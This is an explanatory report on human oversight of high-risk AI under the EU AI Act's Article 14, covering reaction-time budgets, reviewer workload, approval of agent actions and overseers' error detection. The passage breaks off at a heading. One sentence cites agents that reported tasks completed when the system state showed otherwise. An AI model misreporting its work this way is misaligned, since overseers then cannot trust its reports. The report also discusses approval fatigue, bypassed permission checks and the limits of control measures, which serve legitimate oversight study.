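# Human oversight of high-risk AI under Article 14 of the EU AI Act: what effective intervention and override require, including after a successful attack

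## What Article 14 requires, of whom and from when

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to risk, banning a few practices, leaving most systems largely alone, and reserving its strictest requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk. One of those requirements, Article 14 on human oversight, obliges the companies that build high-risk systems to build them so that people can effectively oversee them in use, which includes overriding a system's output and stopping the system. The Act does not define "effectively".

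### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe in detail. One is through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The list includes scoring the creditworthiness of private individuals, so the software a bank uses to score people who apply for a loan is high-risk. The Commission explains that software that scores only companies is not, because this entry concerns natural persons.

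The other route to high-risk status is through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under one of those laws, or is itself such a product, and if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union), narrowed this route somewhat. A component now serves a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and features that only add convenience or improve performance do not count. Software that halts a surgical instrument before it reaches a blood vessel would plausibly qualify, while software that organizes the surgeon's video archive would not. The law firm Orrick,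 in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), adds that a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger health or safety.

Most of the Act's duties fall on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. In the loan example, a software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer (a bank that builds its own scoring system is both). In the operating theatre, the manufacturer of the surgical robot is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to watch the system, perhaps a loan officer or a surgeon.

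According to the European Commission, a deployer can take on the provider's obligations, including the duty to design for oversight, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The provider is the first to judge whether a system is high-risk, and national market surveillance authorities supervise that judgement. It depends on the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider that advertises high-risk uses cannot avoid the classification by excluding those uses in its terms of service.

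### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus, which did not change the article's wording.

Under the basic duty in Article 14(1), providers must design and develop high-risk systems, including the interface between person and machine, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them for as long as they are in use. Providers must meet this duty before anyone begins overseeing the system.

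Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers both normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that a provider ought to expect. On this wording, oversight matters most where risks persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The overseer therefore has to deal with the cases that other safeguards have missed, which are likely to be the hard ones.

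Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ...". The provider can build measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures suitable for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build a screen that shows the loan officer which facts drove a score, and instruct the deployer to have a second officer re-examine a sample of refusals each week.

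Paragraph 4 is the longest and the most practical. The provider must supply the system in such a way that it enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it, and so to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants;
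- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The verbs "disregard", "override" and "reverse" in (d) describe different acts. A loan officer disregards a score by ignoring it and examining the file afresh, and overrides the system's refusal by turning it into an approval. If the refusal has already gone out, the bank reverses it by withdrawing it and repairing the consequences. Item (e) concerns the running system rather than one output, and requires that the system can halt in a "safe state". This is a state in which the halted system causes no unacceptable harm, including harm from its absence.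 A surgical robot that freezes with an instrument inside a patient has stopped, but is not necessarily in a safe state.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

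The qualifier "when technically feasible" applies only to measures that the provider builds into the system. If a provider cannot build one in, paragraph 3 still provides for measures that the deployer implements, so the most natural reading is that the work then passes to the deployer. "As appropriate and proportionate" applies to the five abilities and gives a provider more latitude. A vendor of credit-scoring software, for example, could reasonably argue that its product needs a far simpler stop function than a surgical robot does. But neither phrase appears in paragraph 1, so on the plain wording a provider can argue about which abilities an overseer needs, but not that inconvenience excuses ineffective oversight. No court has tested that reading, since the article does not yet apply.

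### The people, and the limits the system cannot lift

Article 14 mostly covers what the provider delivers. An override also needs someone competent to use it, and Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for that. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority the role requires, and give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, but may organise their own staff and resources. They have a separate duty to suspend a system that presents a risk.

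Authority is the easiest item on that list to overlook. Suppose a bank lets its loan officers depart from a score only with a manager's written consent, and gives them worse performance reviews for asking. Those officers may know the system well and still lack the authority that Article 26(2) requires. The article sets no measure for any of these qualities, such as minimum hours of training or a ratio of overseers to decisions, so a deployer has to justify its own choices.

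Under *Recital 73*, oversight measures should guarantee, "where appropriate", that the system is subject to built-in operational constraints it cannot override and that it responds to the human operator. Recitals are the explanatory preamble of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. A scoring system, for example, might have a fixed ceiling on the loans it can approve without a person, held in a separate program that the model cannot change. Such a limit is a valuable complement to human oversight because it works even when the overseer is looking elsewhere. However, the recital requires only that the *system* be unable to override the constraints, and an intruder who has gained control of the surrounding software may well be able to (Article 15(5) deals with resistance to attacks).

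### Why a person's presence is not enough

According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, whether an Annex III system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. A vendor therefore cannot take its credit-scoring product out of the high-risk class by requiring an officer to sign off each decision. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so adding it can hardly change their classification. The human role can matter only indirectly, as evidence for an exemption: it may help to show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment, or improves work that a person has already completed. The exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people.

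These guidelines are not yet final, as far as the public record shows in early December 2026. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation was due to end on 23 July, and adoption was planned for the end of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, did not report their adoption. The final text will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It will cover only classification, and the Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14.

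Classification aside, Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the clearest explanation of why a compulsory human signature should not count as oversight. They distinguish two arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the process halts, because no decision can take effect without a human contribution. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. With a human on the loop, the process continues, and the person stands outside it with the ability to prevent or change its output. They compare this person to a switch. A computer that carries out its suggestion only if someone approves has a gate, while one that gives a person thirty seconds to object before it goes ahead has a switch, even though the two screens might look almost identical.

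For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. A loan officer who must approve every file, and clicks "approve" without reading it, is a necessary step in each decision but not an overseer. Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A perfunctory human step can satisfy the wording of Article 22, but not Article 14's requirement of *effective* oversight.

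The distinction does not fit Article 14 perfectly. The two-person rule in paragraph 5 is clearly a gate, yet it sits under the heading "Human oversight". Paragraph 4(b) mentions systems that supply recommendations for human decisions, where the natural overseer is often the person who takes the decision. Baum and Laux, who do not aim to interpret the Act's own terms, accept that one person may hold both roles, but they treat this as a design problem because someone who runs a process tends to lose critical distance from it. They suggest a second, independent layer that reviews patterns across many decisions, or an interface that shows where the operator's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. The distinction is therefore probably less useful for interpreting the statute than for testing whether a defective output would have gone through if the overseer had done nothing.

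A human presence that fails this test can cause harm because other people rely on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes how deployers and affected individuals may trust a system too much because they assume that human operators will catch and deal with any anomaly. The bank's managers might then relax their own checks on the scoring system because an officer signs every file, while the officer signs because the managers have approved the system.

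### When the duties begin

Nobody is legally required to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus took effect less than a week before that date and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, such as the safety component of a surgical robot. The deployer's duties in Article 26 apply from the same dates. The legislators wrote in the recitals that they postponed the requirements because the technical standards and the national authorities were both late.

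An Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date, according to Orrick's summary of the rule. This exemption applies to the type and model, not the individual copy. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a scoring system in 2027, a bank could buy another copy with the same design in 2029, and Article 14 would not apply to it. Vendors revise AI products often, so the exemption may be short-lived in practice, depending on which revisions count as significant. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

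The Digital Omnibus moved industrial machinery, such as factory robots, to a part of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit particular requirements of the Act where the product's own law already gives equivalent protection.

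### The draft standard on human oversight

Providers will look to a harmonised standard for the detail that Article 14 lacks. This is a technical specification that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which the Commission explains means that public authorities must show that the product does not comply. Standards are voluntary, but most providers will probably want the presumption.

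The standards are well behind schedule. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

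The draft European standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. In December 2025, interim guidance from the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still referred to a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but oversight now has its own part. The German standards institute published the draft on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry, open to anyone, ran until 7 October. The draft does not yet give any provider a presumption of conformity.

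DIN sells the draft text of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from €105.20, but the table of contents is free. The headings show which problems the drafters thought needed a clause, though not what a provider would have to do. The section on risk management has entries for a "reaction timeframe", the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", and "overload and conflict". The contents then list three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Separate clauses cover measures that the deployer carries out, testing for automation bias, and training material for the "designated person", the draft's term for the overseer. The functions for intervention have a clause each for disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. Remote biometric identification has its own section.

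The list's drafters evidently accept that real-time intervention will sometimes be impossible, which Article 14 acknowledges only through its general phrase about feasibility. No heading in the list refers to deliberate attacks. That may be a sensible division of labour, since the Commission asked for a separate standard on cybersecurity, but it leaves open which document, if either, will set out for providers how oversight should work once an attack has succeeded.

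### What "effectively" has to cover

Even a finished standard may not settle what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts oversight with matters such as documentation and accuracy, which an auditor can check against a list or a numerical threshold. Effective oversight is hard to check this way, partly because, according to Baum and Laux, no ground truth exists for "safe enough" and the result depends on how the technology, the person and the setting interact. The same override screen might work well for an experienced officer with twenty files a day and fail for a new one with four hundred.

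Still, paragraph 2's aim of preventing or minimising harm implies some minimum requirements. The overseer needs enough time to act before the harm occurs, some means of detecting that an output is wrong, and the power to change the outcome, which takes authority within the organisation as well as a button on the screen. There must also be a stop that actually halts the system, and does so safely. Strength in one of these does not make up for the absence of another. A surgeon who sees an instrument drifting and has full authority to halt it cannot protect the patient if the halt takes two seconds and the injury takes one. Paragraph 4 includes detection, override and the stop among its five abilities, but Article 14 does not mention reaction time, on which the other three depend.

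## Whether a person has time to intervene

Article 14 does not set a reaction time, but a provider can work one out for its own system. The time budget is the period between a fault and the harm it would cause. To prevent that harm, six steps must fit within the budget: the system raises an alarm, the overseer notices it, identifies what is wrong, decides what to do and does it, and the system stops.

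### A budget of 90 seconds

Take an invented AI system that controls the pressure in a town's water mains. A sensor fails, the system closes the wrong valve, and a pipe bursts 90 seconds after the fault. Suppose the steps take these times:

| Step | Seconds | Seconds since the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 10 | 10 |
| Noticing | 15 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 40 | 65 |
| Decision | 10 | 75 |
| Action | 5 | 80 |
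| Halt | 20 | 100 |

The overseer presses the stop button 80 seconds after the fault, ten seconds before the pipe bursts. This design would pass a test that timed only the button press. But the system needs another 20 seconds to reopen the valve and bring the pressure down, so the pipe still bursts. To prevent this, the overseer would have to press the button within 70 seconds of the fault.

The alarm and the halt together take 30 seconds, which leaves the overseer 60 seconds for work that takes 70. The provider could try to shorten the diagnosis, perhaps with an alarm that identifies the faulty sensor. Cutting the diagnosis from 40 seconds to 25 would let the overseer finish with five seconds to spare. That margin is too small to rely on, because these are typical times, and an overseer who is on the phone when the alarm sounds will need longer. An automatic stop triggered by the alarm needs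 only the 30 seconds. It will sometimes interrupt the water supply unnecessarily, and it reacts only to faults that its designers foresaw, but in this case a human stop comes too late.

### How nuclear regulation treats human reaction

Nuclear safety has a strict rule for the same problem. The operator of a British nuclear plant must present a safety case, a documented argument that the plant is safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation limits how far that argument may rely on quick human action. Under its guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), safety systems should start automatically for any fast-acting fault, typically one that develops in less than 30 minutes. The plant should stay safe for roughly the first half hour after the control room learns of the problem, even if staff do nothing.

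The 30-minute figure rests on the premise that people are most likely to err just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms at once and do not yet understand the situation. ONR explains that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of response times, and it does not claim that operators need 30 minutes.

The guide then calls for a calculation much like the one above, in which the company running the plant conservatively estimates how long its staff need to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. If the estimate is 12 minutes, the company still may not count on any staff action before minute 30 in its safety case, leaving 18 minutes of margin. If the estimate is 40 minutes, it may count on action from minute 40. In both cases, the staff must finish before the latest time the safety system can start and still make the plant safe.

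Half an hour would be an unreasonable requirement for many AI systems, and ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. Its example is a crane driver, who is already in control of the load, faces only a few obvious faults, and always responds by stopping. A surgeon guiding a robot's instruments is in much the same position. An overseer responsible for a dozen water networks is closer to the reactor operator, because both face many possible faults and must diagnose the problem before acting.

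The burden of proof carries over to AI. ONR expects the company to demonstrate that its staff can act in time, with a margin for uncertainty. If it cannot, ONR expects it to change the plant's design, its mode of operation or the claim itself. Article 14 does not explicitly require such a demonstration, but a provider that relies on a person to stop its system could hardly call the oversight effective without one. The demonstration should also cover every step of the intervention. When the control room sends someone to a valve elsewhere on the site, ONR counts the time spent on communication and travel as well as on turning the valve. Similarly, a hospital that can stop an AI system only by phoning the vendor's support desk should include the time the call takes.

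Under one of the nuclear rules, staff may start a safety system early but must not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly to a continuing demand. Article 14(4)(d), however, lets the overseer override the AI system's output. A provider can satisfy both by keeping the automatic stop outside the AI system. The overseer of the water mains could then overrule any valve setting the AI chooses, but could not cancel the emergency stop while the pressure was still dangerous.

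### Three arrangements for oversight

The draft European standard has three categories of measures: review afterwards, intervention on an alert, and continuous monitoring. They differ in when the person becomes involved, and so in how much harm that person can still prevent.

Reviewing decisions afterwards cannot prevent the first harm, but it can stop the same fault from harming the next person, and it lets the deployer reverse decisions that are still reversible, such as a loan refusal. It also reveals patterns across cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fairness between groups, which an overseer can judge only across many decisions. The paper calls this systemic oversight, which often uses data from days or weeks and leads to changes such as retraining the model. AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, advises against relying mainly on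 after-the-fact review for high-risk systems, because effects on fundamental rights may be difficult to reverse.

When intervention depends on an alert, the overseer does other work until the system issues one. This can prevent harm if the alert goes off and there is enough time to act. It does not help with faults that no alert was designed to detect, and a late alert may leave the overseer little or no time to intervene.

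Continuous monitoring can catch faults without an alarm, and it can also be faster. If the overseer of the water mains were watching the pressure gauge when it began to climb, most of the first 25 seconds in the table would disappear, and the remaining 75 would fit the budget. But the overseer would have to watch that closely for a whole shift in which nothing usually happens, and Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. A provider should therefore not assume that its overseer will save those 25 seconds.

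These arrangements work best together. A radiologist who corrects one faulty AI report can prevent harm to that patient and also alert the people who can retrain or suspend the system.

Sometimes no arrangement lets a person act before the harm occurs. People can still decide beforehand whether to use the system, for which cases, and what reading should trigger the automatic stop. Afterwards, they can find out what happened, repair what they can and decide whether to restart. Whether this satisfies Article 14 probably depends on the harm. If a deployer can correct a wrong decision the next day, later review may well minimise the risk, which is the aim of paragraph 2. But later review cannot help someone killed by the first error, so where that could happen, either an automatic safeguard must act in time or the provider should not offer the system for that use.

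### The workload of reviewers

A bank usually has days rather than seconds to correct a loan refusal, so oversight of its scoring system is usually limited by the number of reviewers rather than their reaction time. Suppose the bank has three reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on this task, for a total of 3 × 7 × 60 = 1,260 minutes. If the system produces 600 decisions a day, they have 2.1 minutes for each. If a proper review takes six minutes, they can review 210 decisions, or 35%, and the other 390 go out without one, even if someone has signed them. This estimate is generous because it leaves no time for breaks, questions from colleagues or the occasional file that takes an hour.

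For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when the volume is high. To do that properly, this bank would need 3,600 minutes of review a day, or nine reviewers instead of three. The expense might cancel much of the saving that led the bank to buy the system. The bank could instead let the system decide only the 210 cases a day that its staff can check.

A third possibility is to select cases by risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering oversight by stakes, with a person involved in each decision above a certain value or affecting vulnerable people, and lighter supervision elsewhere. The bank might review the 150 riskiest decisions and a random 60 of the remaining 450. The random sample is mainly a check on the rule that picks out risky cases, which can itself be wrong, particularly if it relies on the scoring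 system's own confidence. The sample protects few applicants directly. If nine of those 450 decisions were wrong, it would contain about one of them on average.

The bank could also automate less and have its officers decide the hardest applications themselves, which would leave them less time for reviewing. If 60 self-employed applicants need 12 minutes each, they take 720 of the 1,260 minutes, and the officers can review only 90 of the other 540 decisions. That may still be the better use of their time if the system makes most of its mistakes with the self-employed.

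Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward the rapid acceptance of AI outputs among the incentives that undermine oversight. If the bank's managers set a target of 600 signatures a day without changing the staffing, they would create such an incentive. The target would also be hard to reconcile with the deployer's duty under Article 26 to give overseers the support they need.

### Approving what an AI agent does

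Finding time to intervene is even harder with AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out in many steps, using other software. The AI Act does not define agents, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, and that one which screens job applicants is high-risk. Such an agent might read applications, rank the candidates, book interviews and email rejections. If it took 1,000 actions a day and a person spent 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals would take 500 minutes, more than the reviewer's seven-hour day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approving each action over a long task "impossible by construction".

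Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, provides some of the best evidence on how people respond to constant requests for approval. By default, it used to ask before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

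Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, the decline fits approval fatigue, in which people keep approving requests but stop reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same effect with agents generally.

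An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default instead of human approval. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A check like this could relieve an overseer of most routine requests, but it cannot replace the overseer, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons.

Asking for approval only before consequential actions takes less of a person's time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have converged on this design. The agent pauses, presents the relevant information, and continues only after a person has made an explicit decision, which the platform records. Amazon's version also lets the person change the details of an action, not just accept or refuse it.

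How much work this saves depends on how rare consequential actions are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, eight of the recruitment agent's 1,000 actions would need approval, and reviewing them at six minutes each would take 48 minutes. But nearly half of the actions in the sample were in software engineering, where people can undo a great deal. In high-risk uses, deployers often buy the system specifically to take consequential actions. A recruitment agent, for example, might send 100 rejections a day, and reviewing those at six minutes each would take ten hours.

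Approving a plan before the agent starts may be a better use of a person's attention than approving individual requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of its individual requests. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people weren't approving them out of habit, though plans may also give people more to disagree with.

Users also change their approach with experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had moved from a gate to a switch. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, although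 many had little to do with risk. In 17% of them, the user stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

A person watching an agent also has limited time to intervene. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, less than the 70 seconds that the overseer of the water mains needed to notice, diagnose, decide and act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* concludes that real-time observation can help people spot mistakes early, but that they often cannot keep up.

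### Setting limits in advance

Some harm builds up over many actions, so a person approving them one by one would not see it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles the correspondence of the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals go to students seeking supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would object to this pattern but would not notice it from any single refusal.

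Baum and colleagues therefore propose "anticipatory oversight", in which people set the terms on which the agent acts before it begins. They describe four kinds of content, which for the recruitment agent might look like this:

- its purposes, such as producing a shortlist for each vacancy;
- the boundaries of its authority, so that it may read applications and book interviews but may not send a rejection;
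- the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles a case, for example that a career break for childcare should not count against a candidate;
- the triggers for handing a case to a person, such as an unfamiliar foreign qualification, or a sudden rise in the share of older applicants it ranks low.

After each period of work, people check the agent's actions against these terms and revise the terms. A recruiter might find that the agent ranks part-time workers low and add a consideration that nobody had thought to write down.

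The terms are effective only if the mechanism that enforces them is. One such mechanism is a sandbox, a closed environment that prevents the agent from reaching anything outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. A sandbox can easily enforce "may not send a rejection" by denying the agent access to outgoing email. A sandbox cannot enforce fairness towards people who took a career break, because that depends on how the model weighs the evidence. The review afterwards also needs independent records. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise.

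### Whether advance limits satisfy Article 14

Setting limits in advance is almost certainly not enough on its own to satisfy Article 14. Under paragraph 4, overseers should be able to monitor, override and stop the system. Someone who sets the recruitment agent's limits on Monday and does not look at the agent again until Friday can do none of this in between. That person is also not an overseer under Baum and Laux's definition, even though it does not require overseers to take part in every decision.

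The case for anticipatory oversight is much stronger when the limits come with triggers, readable records and a working way to stop the system. Baum and colleagues present such oversight as a complement to intervention, not a substitute for it, and match their proposal to the duties in Article 14(4). Records that people can compare with the agreed terms support monitoring. Terms that state their reasons help people interpret what the agent did. The ability to revise the terms, together with the triggers and technical barriers, supports override and stop. Article 14(3) also strengthens the case, because it ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use and does not require a person to approve each action.

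That reading seems right to the extent that a person can still prevent or repair the harm. It is not settled law, and AESIA's preference for validating every action, given in a non-binding guide, weighs against it. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The EU's chief scientific advisors and its ethics group call for stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse (Ethics Advice Mechanism, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, 16 November 2026). Their statement is advice, but it suggests that a deployer who gives an agent more freedom should expect to do more to oversee it.

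Where the two-person rule in Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, limits set in advance cannot replace the two people who must confirm each identification before the deployer acts on it.

Baum and colleagues developed the proposal for one person supervising one or more agents, and say it needs further work before it can cover an institution or several people sharing the task. Many deployers of high-risk systems are institutions. Under Article 26, the deployer would probably have to write the terms, while the provider would have to build a system that can follow them. It is uncertain whether writing the terms could change an agent so much that the deployer would itself become a provider. Baum and colleagues also doubt that current agents meet their conditions. They argue that the deployer should wait if anticipatory oversight is necessary and a high-risk agent cannot support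 it, but they leave open whether going ahead would breach Article 14.

Each time a trigger hands a case to a person, a new time limit for responding begins. The safest rule for the recruitment agent is to wait until someone answers, since a candidate can usually wait a day. In the water mains, waiting may cause the harm, so the limits must also cover what the system does if nobody answers in time.

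## Noticing that an output is wrong

An overseer who has time to intervene must still notice a reason to do so. They can fail by accepting a wrong output or by changing a correct one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people tell a signal from noise. The signal is an inaccurate or unfair output, and the noise is every output the system gets right.

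### How an overseer can add errors

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer changes. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer changes.

Suppose a bank's scoring system makes 1,000 loan decisions, 50 of them wrong. A loan officer reviews them all, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 10% of the 950 correct decisions. The officer fixes 30 errors and misses 20, but also creates 95 new ones. The bank ends up with 115 wrong decisions, up from 50 before the review.

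This calculation assumes that changing a correct output always creates an error. That is true if the officer can only approve or refuse, but not if the officer asks the applicant for another payslip instead. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If missing an error does more than about 3.2 times (95 ÷ 30) as much harm as changing a correct output, this officer is still worth having. False alarms are more tolerable in surgery, where pausing a robot unnecessarily usually loses only a few seconds, than in lending, where each one is a wrong decision about somebody's loan.

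The EDPS interprets effective oversight as involvement that has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the officer in this example fails that test despite catching most of the system's errors.

The hit rate alone is therefore a poor measure. An officer who changed every decision would catch all 50 errors. Sensitivity, written d', takes both rates into account, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula:

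d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. The officer's sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. A sensitivity of 0 would mean the officer changed right and wrong outputs at the same rate, which is no better than chance.

The other quantity is the threshold, meaning how suspicious an output must look before the officer objects. An officer can lower the threshold without getting any better at telling right from wrong. The table shows the same 1,000 decisions with the officer's sensitivity held at about 1.5:

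| The officer objects | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct decisions spoiled (of 950) | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Very rarely | 6 | 3 | 47 |
| As in the example | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| Often | 40 | 232 | 242 |

This officer does best by objecting very rarely, which prevents three errors for every 1,000 files reviewed. An officer with a sensitivity of 3 and a well-chosen threshold could reduce the total number of errors to about 21. The improvements worth making are therefore those that help an overseer tell right outputs from wrong ones. Urging the officer to be more vigilant may only lower the threshold for objecting.

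*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, notes that a test that counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. A bank creates the same incentive if it praises its officers for every error they find but doesn't count the correct decisions they overturn.

A second opinion can also help. The officer in the example objects to 125 decisions, of which only 30 are wrong. Suppose a second officer with the same hit and false-alarm rates reviews those 125 independently and makes the final decision. About 42 wrong decisions would remain, slightly fewer than with no oversight. In practice the two officers would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

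### The European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals counteract discriminatory AI recommendations. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a small loan to repay.

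About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and against Italians. Human oversight did not prevent the generic AI's bias from affecting the decisions.

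However, the professionals did not follow the AI blindly. The same team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that they chose the applicant the AI graded clearly higher only about 55% of the time. They often followed their own preferences instead, and most Germans and Italians preferred their compatriots. The researchers conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. These findings are compatible because even a weak influence changes the overall pattern if it always pushes in the same direction, and this can happen without any single choice looking wrong.

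The experiment is better evidence about people's willingness to object than about their ability to detect a fault. The researchers had told the professionals that the generic AI took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. But they paid the professionals a few euros based on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and nothing for fairness. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. A bank that rewards its officers only for repaid loans gives them a similar reason to accept a biased score. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

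Outside the JRC's work, Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring remain scarce. Gaudeul and colleagues review earlier research which found that people in public administration and elsewhere rely on AI depending on whether it supports what they already believe. Most of the recent controlled experiments come from medicine, where the AI's output can usually be compared with a correct answer.

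### How often people catch errors

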